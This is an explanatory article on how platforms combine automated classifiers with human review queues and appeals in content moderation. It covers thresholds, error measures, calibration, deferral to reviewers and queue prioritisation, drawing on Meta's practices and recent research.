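# Human review queues and appeals in automated content moderation

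## What do automated moderation systems do, and why do they need people?

Content moderation is deciding which posts, comments, images and accounts may stay on an online platform, and on what terms. Software does most of it on the large platforms. People post billions of items a day on Meta's Facebook and Instagram, far more than the company's thousands of reviewers could read, according to its *How technology detects violations*. Platforms in the European Union file a record each time they restrict something a user has posted. The European Commission counted about 3.8 billion of these records from 367 platforms over six months in 2026. Many were about unsafe or badly described products, and 43% of all the records came from fully automated decisions.

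Automated moderation systems usually use a classifier, a model that scores how likely an item is to break a given rule. Some items then go to a human review queue, where they wait for a person's decision. A user who disagrees with the outcome can file an appeal, a request to reconsider the decision.

### From a pile of reports to a ranked queue

Facebook at first relied on users to report posts, which staff reviewed in the order the reports arrived. *How We Review Content*, written in August 2020 by King and Gotimer, both directors at the company, describes the move away from that system. Software now searched for violations before anyone reported them, removed content when it was nearly certain of a violation, and ranked the rest for human reviewers by likely harm, speed of spread and likelihood of a violation. Facebook had handled spam this way for years and planned to do the same for every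 kind of violation.

Meta later explained that when reviewers took posts in order of arrival, they spent too much of their time on trivial or plainly innocent ones, and many of their decisions were of little use for improving the software. King and Gotimer acknowledged that ranking also has a drawback, because reviewers would be less likely to look at a minor report about a post that few people see. In March 2026 Meta announced a further move towards enforcement led by newer AI systems wherever these beat the existing ones in tests. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, people still make decisions such as the final appeal against a disabled account.

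### The path of one post

Suppose a user uploads a picture with a caption. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes the stages that follow; other platforms differ in the details.

Rate limits come first. They cap how fast an account can post or do anything else, and they catch bots. Next, matching software compares an uploaded picture with a bank of material that the platform has already judged to break its rules. It does this by comparing hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from each file. Ordinary cryptographic hashes are unsuitable because rotating or watermarking a picture changes its hash. Platforms therefore use perceptual hashes, which depend only on features a viewer would notice, as *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) explains. Platforms usually remove a picture that matches.

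Deciding how loose a match to accept is difficult. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives an example with three pictures. The first shows a false headline about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first, with a computer's menu bar across the top. In the third, two changed words make the headline true. A strict matcher misses the screenshot, while a loose one also deletes the picture with the true headline.

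Matching finds only copies of content that someone has already judged. For new content, the platform needs classifiers, which score the picture and the caption. At Meta, one model makes the prediction and a separate system decides whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a person. The second system acts when a score reaches a set threshold. By changing these thresholds, a platform can become stricter or more lenient overnight without retraining any model.

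In the simplest arrangement, the system acts alone on clear cases and sends a person only the posts that score close to the threshold. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) notes that small sites sometimes skip human review and delete posts based on the score alone. If our picture reaches a reviewer, that person should have the right language and subject knowledge and can pass a hard case to specialists, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. The reviewer also labels which rule the post broke, and Meta trains its classifiers on those labels.

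If no system flags the picture, it stays up, though other users may still report it. Users in the EU can also notify the platform that a post is illegal. Meta has people handle all of these notices, checking the post first against Meta's rules and then against the law. Facebook received about 654,000 of them from users in the first half of 2025, and roughly a fifth led to removal or to blocking in one country. When the platform acts on a post, it notifies the author, who can appeal. A person whose report the platform turned down can also appeal.

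How much of this happens without a person depends heavily on the rule. The table shows Facebook's removals of unpaid posts in the EU from January to June 2025, with shares computed from Meta's counts.

| Rule | Removals | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
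| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All removals | 23.8 million | 81% |

Spam makes up nearly half of the total. Without it, the automated share falls from 81% to 66%. Meta says bullying is near the bottom because whether a remark is bullying often depends on the relationship between two people, and little of that shows in the post. These percentages reflect who made the decisions, not how accurate they were, so a wrong automated removal counts the same as a right one.

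### Lesser sanctions, and decisions on accounts

Besides removing a post, a platform can demote it so that fewer people see it in their feeds, attach a fact-checking label, put a warning in front of it, set an age limit, block it in one country or stop recommending it. A demoted post has not necessarily broken any rule. Meta demoted posts about 9 million times in the EU in that half-year because fact-checkers had disputed them, and says that demotion does not indicate a violation of its standards. Users could easily miss the demotion of their own posts, since the posts are still there. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to give reasons for demotions as well as removals. Article 17, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, also requires them to give reasons for stopping payments or suspending a service or an account.

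Platforms usually decide whether to restrict an account based on its history of violations. Meta's *Restricting accounts* describes a system in which each removed post generally adds a strike. The first strike only brings the author a warning. A user with two to six strikes temporarily loses some features, such as posting in groups. The seventh strike blocks all posting for a day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for a week and the tenth for 30 days. A user who keeps breaking the rules after that can lose the account. More serious violations bring longer restrictions from the first strike. A successful appeal restores the post and cancels the strike.

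So an error on one post can keep affecting the user after the post is gone. If a system wrongly removes 0.5% of innocent posts, someone who writes 1,000 of them can expect about five wrongful removals, enough to lose features under Meta's scheme if none is corrected. This assumes that errors are spread evenly across users, but a person whose dialect or subject the classifier misclassifies will have more posts wrongly removed.

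Platforms also close accounts for reasons other than repeated bad posts. Facebook terminated 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the same six months, 97% of them automatically. Meta classified nearly all of the terminations under "account integrity".

### Counting the errors

A hypothetical set of 1,000,000 posts, 10,000 of which break a rule, is enough to define the measures. A classifier flags 9,000 of the posts that break the rule and 4,950 of the 990,000 that don't.

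| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 4,950 | 13,950 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 985,050 | 986,050 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the platform removes everything flagged, the 4,950 flagged posts that broke no rule are wrongful removals, or false positives. The 1,000 rule-breaking posts that were not flagged are missed violations, or false negatives. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the platform acted on, here 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of the posts it acted on that broke a rule, here 9,000 out of 13,950, or about 65%.

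More than a third of the removals are wrong, even though the classifier errs on only 0.5% of innocent posts. Innocent posts outnumber the others 99 to 1, so even a tiny error rate on them produces thousands of mistakes. Precision therefore depends on how common violations are. If only 1,000 of the million posts broke the rule, precision would drop to about 15% with the same two error rates. With 100,000 violations, it would rise to about 95%. Overall accuracy obscures this. The classifier in the table classifies 99.4% of posts correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would classify 99% correctly.

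Raising the threshold generally means fewer wrongful removals but more missed violations. Human review can reduce wrongful removals without raising the threshold. If reviewers checked the 13,950 flagged posts before the system acted on them, and never made a mistake, they would save all 4,950 that broke no rules, with about 1.4% of the work of reading every post. This would not help with the 1,000 missed violations, which reach the queue only if somebody reports them.

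Prevalence is the share of all content views that are views of rule-breaking content. Unlike precision and recall, it counts views rather than posts. Suppose the million posts drew 100 million views, and the rule-breaking ones got 200,000 of these, many before the platform removed them. Prevalence is then 0.2%, although 1% of the posts broke the rule. If one missed post goes viral and gets another 800,000 views, prevalence rises to about 1%, while precision and recall stay the same.

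### Why some cases stay unclear

All of these measures require a right answer for each post, but for many posts the text alone is not enough to determine one.

Automated moderation has long had trouble with quotation. Philosophers distinguish using a phrase from mentioning it, and people who argue against a hateful or false claim often mention it, as do journalists, teachers and witnesses. Someone who objects that it is inaccurate to call a vaccine "an experimental gene therapy" has typed the same phrase as someone spreading the claim. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested language models on pairs of harmful statements and rebuttals. GPT-4, the best of them, labelled about 9% of the rebuttals to hate speech as hateful. Across hate speech and misinformation together, it misjudged 16% of the rebuttals where it had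 also failed to tell mention from use, and under 5% of those where it had not. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these rates are too, but rebuttals still share the wording that causes the confusion. Satire presents much the same difficulty, and it usually has no quotation marks.

To judge a post containing a reclaimed slur, a word that a community has taken back for its own use, a moderation system often needs to know who is speaking, and it lacks that information. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, showed 300 posts containing such words to 21 annotators from the communities concerned. They asked each annotator twice whether a moderation system should report the post, first supposing that its author belonged to the group and then that the author did not. The annotators' answers changed depending on who they supposed the author was. Perspective API, a widely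 used scorer of abusive language, gave each post a single score. For posts with the n-word, the average difference between that score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported was 0.42 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when they imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. In effect, the system treated every author as an outsider. Some of its other large errors came from gaps in knowledge, such as not recognizing a British word for cigarettes or a paraphrased song lyric.

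More information would settle cases like those, but not every case, because the annotators also disagreed with one another. Their agreement never exceeded 0.33 on any question, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. The sample was small and came through networks of AI researchers, so the exact values deserve little weight. Some of the disagreement was again about context. One annotator took a joke about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. But in interviews, annotators also traced their judgments to their own history with the word, which more information about a post would not change.

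Vague rules make this worse. Chance and Chang (2026) argue in *Policy Over Purpose* that rules written for a language model are bound to leave gaps, since they have to fit in a prompt and still cover many kinds of harm. They ran eight models on the same 300 posts and found that the models agreed with the annotators' majority verdict at a rate close to chance. This is weaker evidence against the models than it looks, because the models date from around 2024 and the annotators barely agreed with one another, which makes their majority verdict an unreliable standard. More tellingly, when they told one model, ShieldGemma, that reclaimed language was not a violation, it became more lenient towards hostile uses as well as friendly ones.

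A lack of information and a disagreement about the rule need different remedies. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked people to rate how toxic online comments were, and measured each rater's own uncertainty (ambiguity) separately from differences between raters (disagreement). For the most ambiguous tenth of comments, added context cut ambiguity by about 26%. For the most disputed tenth, guidelines that came out of a discussion among raters cut disagreement by about 11%. Adding context to every comment raised disagreement by 3.5%, possibly because people who understand a remark better discover that they object to different things. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) applies the distinction to AI agents that judge the same post. If the agents understand the post the same way and still reach opposite verdicts, a better model will not help, and somebody has to choose which values come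 first.

Adding a human reviewer therefore does not solve the problem by default. A reviewer who sees only the text lacks the same facts as the classifier, and helps only by knowing or finding out more. When the rule itself is in dispute, a reviewer's decision is one of several defensible answers, and the lasting remedy is for the platform to write a clearer rule. Disputed posts are also hard to find. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) reports that a model can be more confident about posts on which people disagree more, so a platform that sends reviewers only the posts its model scores with low confidence may never show them the satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language that people disagree about most.

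## Which cases are sent to a human reviewer?

Platforms mostly use classifier scores to choose cases for review, with two thresholds. The system removes posts that score above the upper threshold, leaves up posts that score below the lower one, and sends those in between to a reviewer. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals about Meta's decisions, describes the same three outcomes in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*.

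Platforms differ in how many decisions they leave to software. YouTube allows automated decisions when a violation is very likely, but in most cases its system only flags a video and a trained reviewer decides. The main exceptions are spam and re-uploads of videos that reviewers have already rejected. On Facebook in the EU, by contrast, software makes about four in five removals.

### Setting the thresholds by cost

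The right thresholds depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rule, and suppose that a missed violation counts as a loss of 10 units, a wrongful removal as 5 and a review as 1. Leaving the post up is a mistake only if it breaks the rule, so the expected loss is p × 10. Removing it is a mistake only if it doesn't, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × 5. If the reviewer never errs, the expected loss from a review is always 1.

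| p | Leave up | Remove | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 1 | Leave up |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 | Review |
| 0.6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | Review |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.5 | 1 | Remove |

Without a reviewer, the platform would choose the option with the lower expected cost, which is p × 10 for leaving the post up and (1 − p) × 5 for removing it. Review is therefore worthwhile when the lower of the two is more than 1, the cost of a review, which is the case when p is between 0.1 and 0.8. In general, the lower threshold is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed violation, and the upper threshold is 1 minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrongful removal.

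Review saves the most at p = 1/3, where leaving the post up and removing it have the same expected cost. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) covers the special case in which both mistakes cost the same. The value of a review, before subtracting its cost, is then the smaller of p and 1 − p, so a platform with a fixed number of reviews should use them on the posts with p closest to 0.5. This rule selects the wrong posts when the two mistakes have different costs.

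A change in moderation policy can amount to a change in these costs. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that its filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025). This is equivalent to assigning a higher cost to wrongful removals. If that cost rises from 5 to 20 in the example, the upper threshold moves from 0.8 to 0.95, and all the posts between those scores now need a reviewer. A platform with no reviewers to spare would have to use a single threshold for removal, which would rise from 0.33 to 0.67.

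Reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range of scores worth reviewing. Suppose a reviewer misjudges a share e of the posts that break the rule and the same share of those that don't. A review then costs 1 + e × (p × 10 + (1 − p) × 5), and comparing this with the costs of the other two options gives new thresholds.

| Reviewer's error rate | Review pays when p is between |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 and 0.80 |
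| 10% | 0.16 and 0.64 |
| 20% | 0.22 and 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.29 and 0.38 |
| 35% or more | never |

The calculation assumes that reviewers are equally likely to make a mistake on any post. If their mistakes are concentrated on posts that are also hard for the classifier, review helps least in the middle of the range, where the table shows the most benefit.

For some rules, no upper threshold works well. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets, sampled to represent one day on Twitter in September 2022, and scored them with the best available classifier for each of eight languages. About 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language, and GPT-5.1 did no better. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, 38% were merely offensive,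 meaning they contained swearing or insults but no attack on a protected group.

The same scores were still good enough for choosing which tweets to send to reviewers. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. Roughly one in 20 of these high-scoring tweets would be hateful, so reviewing them all is worthwhile only if catching one violation justifies about 20 reviews. A platform may well decide that it does for hate speech.

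### When a score is not a probability

All of these thresholds depend on the classifier being calibrated, which means, for example, that about 70% of the posts it scores 0.7 break the rule. To check this, an evaluator sorts labelled posts into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its posts that break the rule. The average gap, weighted by the number of posts in each bin, is the expected calibration error. Evaluators often apply the same test to a model's confidence in its verdict, comparing it with how often the verdict is right.

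Calibration is different from the ability to rank posts. If a programmer halved every score of a calibrated classifier, the ranking would stay the same, but posts with a 90% chance of breaking the rule would score 0.45 and go to a reviewer instead of being removed. On a platform where 1% of posts break the rule, a classifier that gave every post a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't help separate the posts that break the rule from the rest.

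Accurate classifiers can be badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares models that screen conversations with chatbots and finds that two of the most accurate, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, give less reliable confidence estimates than the paper's own model. It also counts the cases that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. These errors are the most damaging for a platform with two thresholds, because the system acts on them without human review.

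Calibration also gets worse as content changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier trained when 20% of posts were unsafe and still in use when 35% are. If unsafe posts have become more common but otherwise look the same, the platform can correct the scores by multiplying the odds each one implies by about 2.15, because the overall odds that a post is unsafe have risen from 0.25 to 0.54. A post that scores 0.05 now has a 10% chance of being unsafe, and one that scores 0.65 has an 80% chance. With the costs used above, the platform should therefore review posts that score between 0.05 and 0.65. If it keeps the old thresholds of 0.1 and 0.8, it leaves up some posts it should have reviewed and pays reviewers to read others it could have removed without review.

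The guide cites work by Li and Yang in which as few as 50 newly labelled examples restored most of the lost calibration. That is encouraging for cases where only the frequency of violations has changed. New slang or a new kind of scam is harder to handle, because the old scores may no longer rank the posts properly. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to estimate whether a chatbot's safety filter had made the right decision, and tested them on 13 datasets not used in training. For the best combination of model and filter, confidence and accuracy differed by about 21 percentage points on average.

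A change in the platform's rules causes a similar problem, since the classifier's scores are still based on the old rule. Some newer models accept a written definition along with the post, which should let a platform update the rule without retraining. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, tested this on four hate-speech datasets by giving the models each dataset's own definition. Adding the definitions changed up to 28% of the models' predictions but didn't consistently make them more accurate. A platform that rewrites a rule therefore needs freshly labelled posts to reset its thresholds, even if its model accepts the new definition.

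### What a middling score leaves out

A classifier can give a post a score of 0.5 for two reasons. It may have trained on thousands of similar posts, half of which broke the rule, or the post may contain a word it has never encountered, which makes the score little more than a guess. More labelled examples would fix the second problem, but they would help with the first only if they included new information, such as who wrote each post.

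Researchers call uncertainty that more data would remove "epistemic" or "model" uncertainty, and uncertainty that would remain "aleatoric" or "data" uncertainty. One way to separate them is to train several classifiers on the same task and compare their scores. If ten classifiers all give a post 0.5, the uncertainty lies in the data. If five give it 0.05 and five give it 0.95, the average is also 0.5, but the classifiers have learned different things, and more examples would probably make them agree. When a reviewer labels the second kind of post, the label also improves later predictions.

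The average can also be a poor guide when posts differ in how much harm they do. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, criticize fixed thresholds on a post's expected harm for this reason. Suppose that half the posts of one kind do slight harm (+0.1) and half do slight good (−0.1). Their average is zero, exactly on the borderline, but a wrong decision about any of them matters little. Among posts of another kind, 60% do serious harm (+5) and 40% do as much good (−5). The average is +1, so the system removes them all, and removing the good ones loses an average of 2 units per post. Reviewers should spend their time on the second kind, even though its average is further from the borderline. Lykouris and Weng also object that fixed thresholds don't adjust for how busy the reviewers are.

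More training examples may not remove uncertainty that comes from disagreement among people. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four small language models on four datasets in which several people had labelled each message. All four were less certain about messages on which people disagreed more. But when the models gave a label that no annotator had chosen, the larger ones were more confident than the smaller ones. Model confidence is therefore a fair guide to human disagreement on average, but it is unreliable for some of the cases that most need a second opinion.

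Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, therefore train a model to predict disagreement directly, alongside toxicity. Moderators choose how much predicted disagreement should trigger a review. The system also uses conformal prediction, a method that gives each post a set of possible labels in place of a single one. It works like this:

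1. Set aside some labelled posts and record, for each, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
2. Find the value that, say, 90% of these numbers do not exceed. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new post, keep every label for which 1 minus the model's probability is at most 0.7, meaning every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

A post with a 90% chance of being toxic gets only the label "toxic", and the system can act. A post with a 50% chance gets both "toxic" and "not toxic" and goes to a reviewer. With two labels, this is the same as the two-threshold rule, except that the thresholds, 0.3 and 0.7, come from data instead of costs. The method is attractive because it guarantees that the set of labels will contain the correct one at least 90% of the time, however badly calibrated the model is.

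The guarantee has two weaknesses in moderation. It holds only while new posts resemble the ones set aside, so it fails under the same shifts that spoil calibration. It is also an average over all posts, so if violations are rare, a system could miss all of them and still meet the guarantee. Designers can prevent this by requiring a separate guarantee for violations.

Cases can also be chosen for review by testing whether the system's decision changes when the same message is written differently. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) runs a moderation system on two versions of a message, one in plain English and one that mixes languages, and sends the message to a reviewer if the outcomes differ. This catches some errors that the system makes with high confidence. A live platform would have to produce the second version itself, for instance by translating the post.

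### Does choosing by uncertainty help?

In the standard experiment on this question, *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared reviewing the comments with the highest toxicity scores, which was common practice, with reviewing those scored closest to 0.5. They trained versions of BERT, an early language model, on about 200,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and, to imitate use on unfamiliar material, on about a million comments from news sites. Simulated moderators, who never made mistakes, reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments.

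In this setup, the accuracy of the whole system equals the model's accuracy plus the share of comments reviewed times the share of reviewed comments that the model got wrong. Kivlichan and colleagues call this last share review efficiency. If a model is 92% accurate, moderators read 5% of the comments and the model was wrong on 40% of those, the system is 94% accurate. Review efficiency was more than 30 percentage points higher with uncertainty-based review. On the Wikipedia comments, changing how comments were chosen for review also improved the combined system more than switching to any of the better models the researchers tried.

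On the news comments, the advantage lasted only until moderators could review about 2% of the total. Above that, choosing the comments with the highest toxicity scores caught more of the model's errors. Kivlichan and colleagues say this happened because most of the model's errors were false alarms, many with high scores. If the scores were well calibrated, the comments scored nearest 0.5 would be the most likely errors at any volume of review, so the result is also a sign of how badly calibration suffered on unfamiliar comments.

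The experiment counted both kinds of mistake equally and assumed the system could remove comments without human approval. On a platform like YouTube, where a person confirms most removals, reviewers also have to see the highest-scoring posts, or those posts stay up. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest sending reviewers a mixture of high-scoring and uncertain posts on such platforms.

### Learning to defer

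Sending reviewers the kinds of posts that the classifier most often gets wrong makes sense only if reviewers do better on them. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 40% of satirical posts and reviewers are wrong on 38%, while for posts in a regional dialect the figures are 20% and 2%. Reviewing 50 satirical posts would prevent one error on average, while reviewing 50 dialect posts would prevent nine, even though the classifier is weaker on satire.

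Learning to defer builds this comparison into training. The system consists of a classifier, which judges posts, and a rejector, which decides who judges each post. Training adjusts both together to make the following total as small as possible:

- for each post the system keeps, the cost of the classifier's error, if it makes one;
- for each post it hands over, the cost of the reviewer's error, if there is one, plus the cost of the review.

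The best rejector sends a post to a reviewer exactly when the classifier's expected loss is higher than the reviewer's expected loss plus the cost of the review. If the reviewer is perfect, this reduces to the two-threshold rule. Training the classifier and rejector together lets the classifier specialize in the posts it will decide itself, because it no longer needs to be good at the others, so the classifier that is most accurate on its own may not be the best one to pair with reviewers.

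This is difficult because training needs posts for which the developers know the right answer, the classifier's answer and the reviewer's answer, and right answers are scarce for disputed posts. Muric and Minton cite a proof that finding the best pair is NP-hard in general, even for simple linear models, so practical methods use approximations.

Some evidence suggests that people and models have difficulty with the same posts. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) showed 1,854 American adults pairs of posts and asked which was likelier to break a policy modelled on X's. Six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, judged the same pairs. The models wrote more on harder pairs, and people took longer. Time and text measure effort rather than accuracy, so people could still be better on the hard cases. But a platform that assumes they are better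 without checking may pay for reviews that change little. Extra information can give reviewers an advantage, and Meta sometimes gives them background on reclaimed slurs.

In conditional delegation, people choose in advance which posts a model may judge. For *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), Lai, Carton and colleagues recruited 240 crowdworkers to write at least ten keywords each. The model could then report only comments that contained one of the keywords and that it judged toxic. Some participants saw the model's predictions, with or without explanations, while a comparison group wrote ordinary keyword rules that reported every matching comment. Half of the participants worked with Wikipedia comments like those in the model's training data, and the other half worked with Reddit comments.

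On both sites, the keywords raised the model's precision above what it achieved alone. The combination also beat ordinary keyword rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit, where the model was too poor. Even with a threshold of 0.93, only 58% of the Reddit comments it reported were toxic. Showing people the words the model relied on most made their results on Reddit slightly worse, apparently because it led them to choose common swear words that were often harmless there. Lai and colleagues didn't measure what the rules missed or the work of reviewing the remaining comments, so the study supports limiting a model to the kind of content it was trained on more than any particular way of sharing work with reviewers.

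More recent work applies the idea to large language models (LLMs), general text models that can judge a post against a written policy. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small second model to predict whether an LLM's verdict was right. It used the probabilities behind the LLM's answer, its stated confidence, and whether its answer marked the evidence or the policy as inconclusive. Separating those two cases lets a platform send posts with too little evidence to a senior reviewer and gaps in the policy to the people who write it. Asking the LLM to reason step by step before answering made it more confident but did not improve calibration.

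With GPT-4o-mini on a set of English texts, using the second model instead of the best simple measure of uncertainty cut the number of cases sent to people from 331 to 148 and the reported cost from $132 to $38. This overstates the saving, because the formula adds a cost for every missed error and also subtracts a credit for every error caught. Reviewing nothing would cost $127 for 150 errors, or about $0.85 per error. A review costs about $0.54, so the 148 reviews alone cost about $80. If each error counts only once, the total is roughly $120, only slightly less than reviewing nothing.

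The second model was still much better than the simple measure, whose 331 reviews would cost about $180. But at these prices, a review is worth its cost only when the LLM's answer has at least a 64% chance of being wrong, which is rare for any useful model. Better selection saves a lot of money only where mistakes cost much more than reviews. The gains were uneven on a second dataset of 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, and error predictions got worse for some LLMs. All the LLMs in the study are now well behind the best available.

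### Other ways into the queue

Any method based on scores will overlook violations that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. Platforms need other routes to find these.

User reports are the oldest route to human review. A platform can combine a report with the post's score. If users report rule-breaking posts ten times as often as innocent ones, a report on a post with a score of 0.05 raises the probability of a violation to about 34%, well above the lower threshold in the example. A report is much weaker evidence if people often report posts merely because they dislike them. Nor does a report guarantee human review. At Meta, software handles reports where it can analyse the content, and it may take no action. Reports have nonetheless become more important at Meta, because Zuckerberg's announcement also limited the company's automatic searches to illegal and severe violations. For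 less severe violations, Meta now waits for a report.

Trusted flaggers are organizations, such as child protection groups, with expertise in a particular kind of harmful content. Article 22 of the DSA requires platforms to prioritize notices from flaggers that a national regulator has approved. YouTube also runs its own programme. It may review reports from flaggers in that programme sooner, but it applies the same standards as it does to other reports and does not remove the reported videos automatically.

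Reviewers check random samples to measure errors. To learn how many removals were wrong, a platform has to re-examine a sample of them, including those no person has seen. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that the company tracks the number of mistakes as well as the rate because, at a constant precision of 90%, doubling removals from one million to two million also doubles the wrongful ones, from 100,000 to 200,000. Finding missed violations requires a sample of the posts left up, and reviewers must read many of these when violations are rare. At the rate Tonneau and colleagues found, they would read 10,000 random tweets to find about 29 hateful ones. These samples are still useful because a platform that labels only the posts its classifier selects cannot see what the classifier misses.

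For some decisions a platform may require human review whatever the score. This makes sense when mistakes in both directions are very serious, as with a threat of violence that might lead to a call to the police. If a missed violation is 1,000 times as bad as having to do a review, and a wrongful action 500 times as bad, review is the best choice whenever the probability of a violation is between 0.001 and 0.998. Platforms rarely publish which categories they treat this way, but the time they take to act gives some indication. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) found that the social network Bluesky typically took hours or days to apply labels such as "threat" and "intolerant", which suggests that people were involved.

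## In what order do reviewers see the cases, and what happens when there are too many?

A reviewer may read a queued post within minutes, after a week or never, depending on where it ranks. The simplest way to combine the three factors that Meta uses (severity, virality and the likelihood of a violation) is to multiply them:

expected harm = severity × probability of a violation × future views

Severity here means the harm each view does if the post breaks the rule. If two posts are equally severe, one with a 90% chance of breaking the rule and 1,000 views still to come scores 900, and one with a 30% chance and 50,000 views to come scores 15,000. The second is reviewed first, even though it probably doesn't break the rule. The first would have to be about 17 times as severe to be reviewed before it. Only future views count, because a review can't undo past ones.

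Reviews also take different amounts of time, so Facebook's measure of a review's value, which Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe in *QUEST*, weighs the harm prevented against the effort. If the post with 15,000 points is a video that takes ten minutes to check and the other is a caption that takes 30 seconds, the video is worth 1,500 points a minute and the caption 1,800. The caption should then go first after all.

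Multiplying by views works badly for harm that doesn't depend on audience size. A threat against one person might get 20 views, so even with a 90% chance of a violation and ten times the usual severity, it scores only 180. Meta corrects for this in its "integrity value", which adds a constant to predicted future views before multiplying by severity, according to *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022). With a constant of 10,000, the threat scores about 90,000 and the viral post 18,000. Choosing the constant means judging how much of the harm doesn't depend on audience size. If a platform sets it too low, threats and stalking will stay at the back of the queue.

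The formula also gives no priority to posts that software has removed by mistake, since nobody is viewing them. In *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), however, several of Reddit's volunteer moderators say they begin with posts that the site's filters have held back, often to restore mistaken removals quickly. Others begin with user reports, and some follow no order because they intend to review everything anyway.

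### When cases arrive faster than reviewers can decide them

Reviewers on a large platform can't get through every case. Suppose 10,000 cases arrive every hour and 200 reviewers decide 40 each. They finish 8,000, so the backlog grows by 2,000 an hour. After six hours 12,000 cases are waiting, and if reviewers take them in order of arrival, a new case waits an hour and a half. After a full day the wait is six hours. Another 50 reviewers would stop the growth but would not clear the existing backlog.

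Ranking changes which cases are in the backlog, but not how many. Suppose 10,000 cases arrive each hour and reviewers can read 8,000. If they always take the highest-ranked case, they read the top 8,000 fairly promptly and never reach the other 2,000, which stay up or down as the software left them. The ranking in effect sets a threshold for human review that rises with the workload, so a post that reviewers would have read one day may go unread on a busier one.

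Waits can also be long when there are just enough reviewers. Cases come in bursts, and a team that is busy nearly all the time has little spare time to catch up. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average time to a decision is proportional to 1 / (1 − u), where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If that share rises from 90% to 99%, the average time to a decision becomes ten times as long.

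Software also routes cases to different reviewers by language and subject, as Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) explains. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 hourly cases are in Thai and ten of the 200 reviewers read Thai. Those ten can decide 400 cases an hour, so after six hours 3,600 Thai cases are waiting and a new one waits nine hours. A new case in any other language waits a little over one hour, a difference that an average for the whole platform would hide.

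### Facebook's queue simulator

Facebook built QUEST, a simulator of its review system, to predict the effects of changes before making them. Standard queueing formulas assume steady arrivals and enough staff, but Makhijani and colleagues say that neither assumption holds at Facebook. Live experiments are also difficult because most reviewers work on several queues, so a change to one queue affects others.

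The simulator replays past cases, using each one's arrival time, classifier score, growth in views, review time in minutes and final decision. It also uses the reviewers' schedules and skills. Whenever a simulated reviewer becomes free, the program assigns them the most important case from the queues they are qualified for. A case can move to another queue if no reviewer knows the language, and a live video can return to the queue to be reviewed again later.

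In one example, there are three queues and reviewers in Texas, India and the Philippines, and Facebook considers moving one of the queues to Texas. Total reviewer hours would stay at 1,660, but the share spent on cases would rise from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision would increase about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. The simple formula above would predict a ninefold increase, so most of the effect comes from reviewers having less idle time.

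Facebook groups its queues into segments, and under strict ranking, which always empties the most important segment first, reviewers may never reach the lower ones. Makhijani and colleagues compared strict ranking with a fixed split, in which 60% of reviewers' cases came from segments A and C together and 40% from B. Most of the valuable cases were in A and C, but strict ranking sent reviewers through A, then B, then C. When reviewers were scarce, strict ranking prevented more harm because they spent nearly all their time on A. With more reviewers, the split did better because they reached C sooner.

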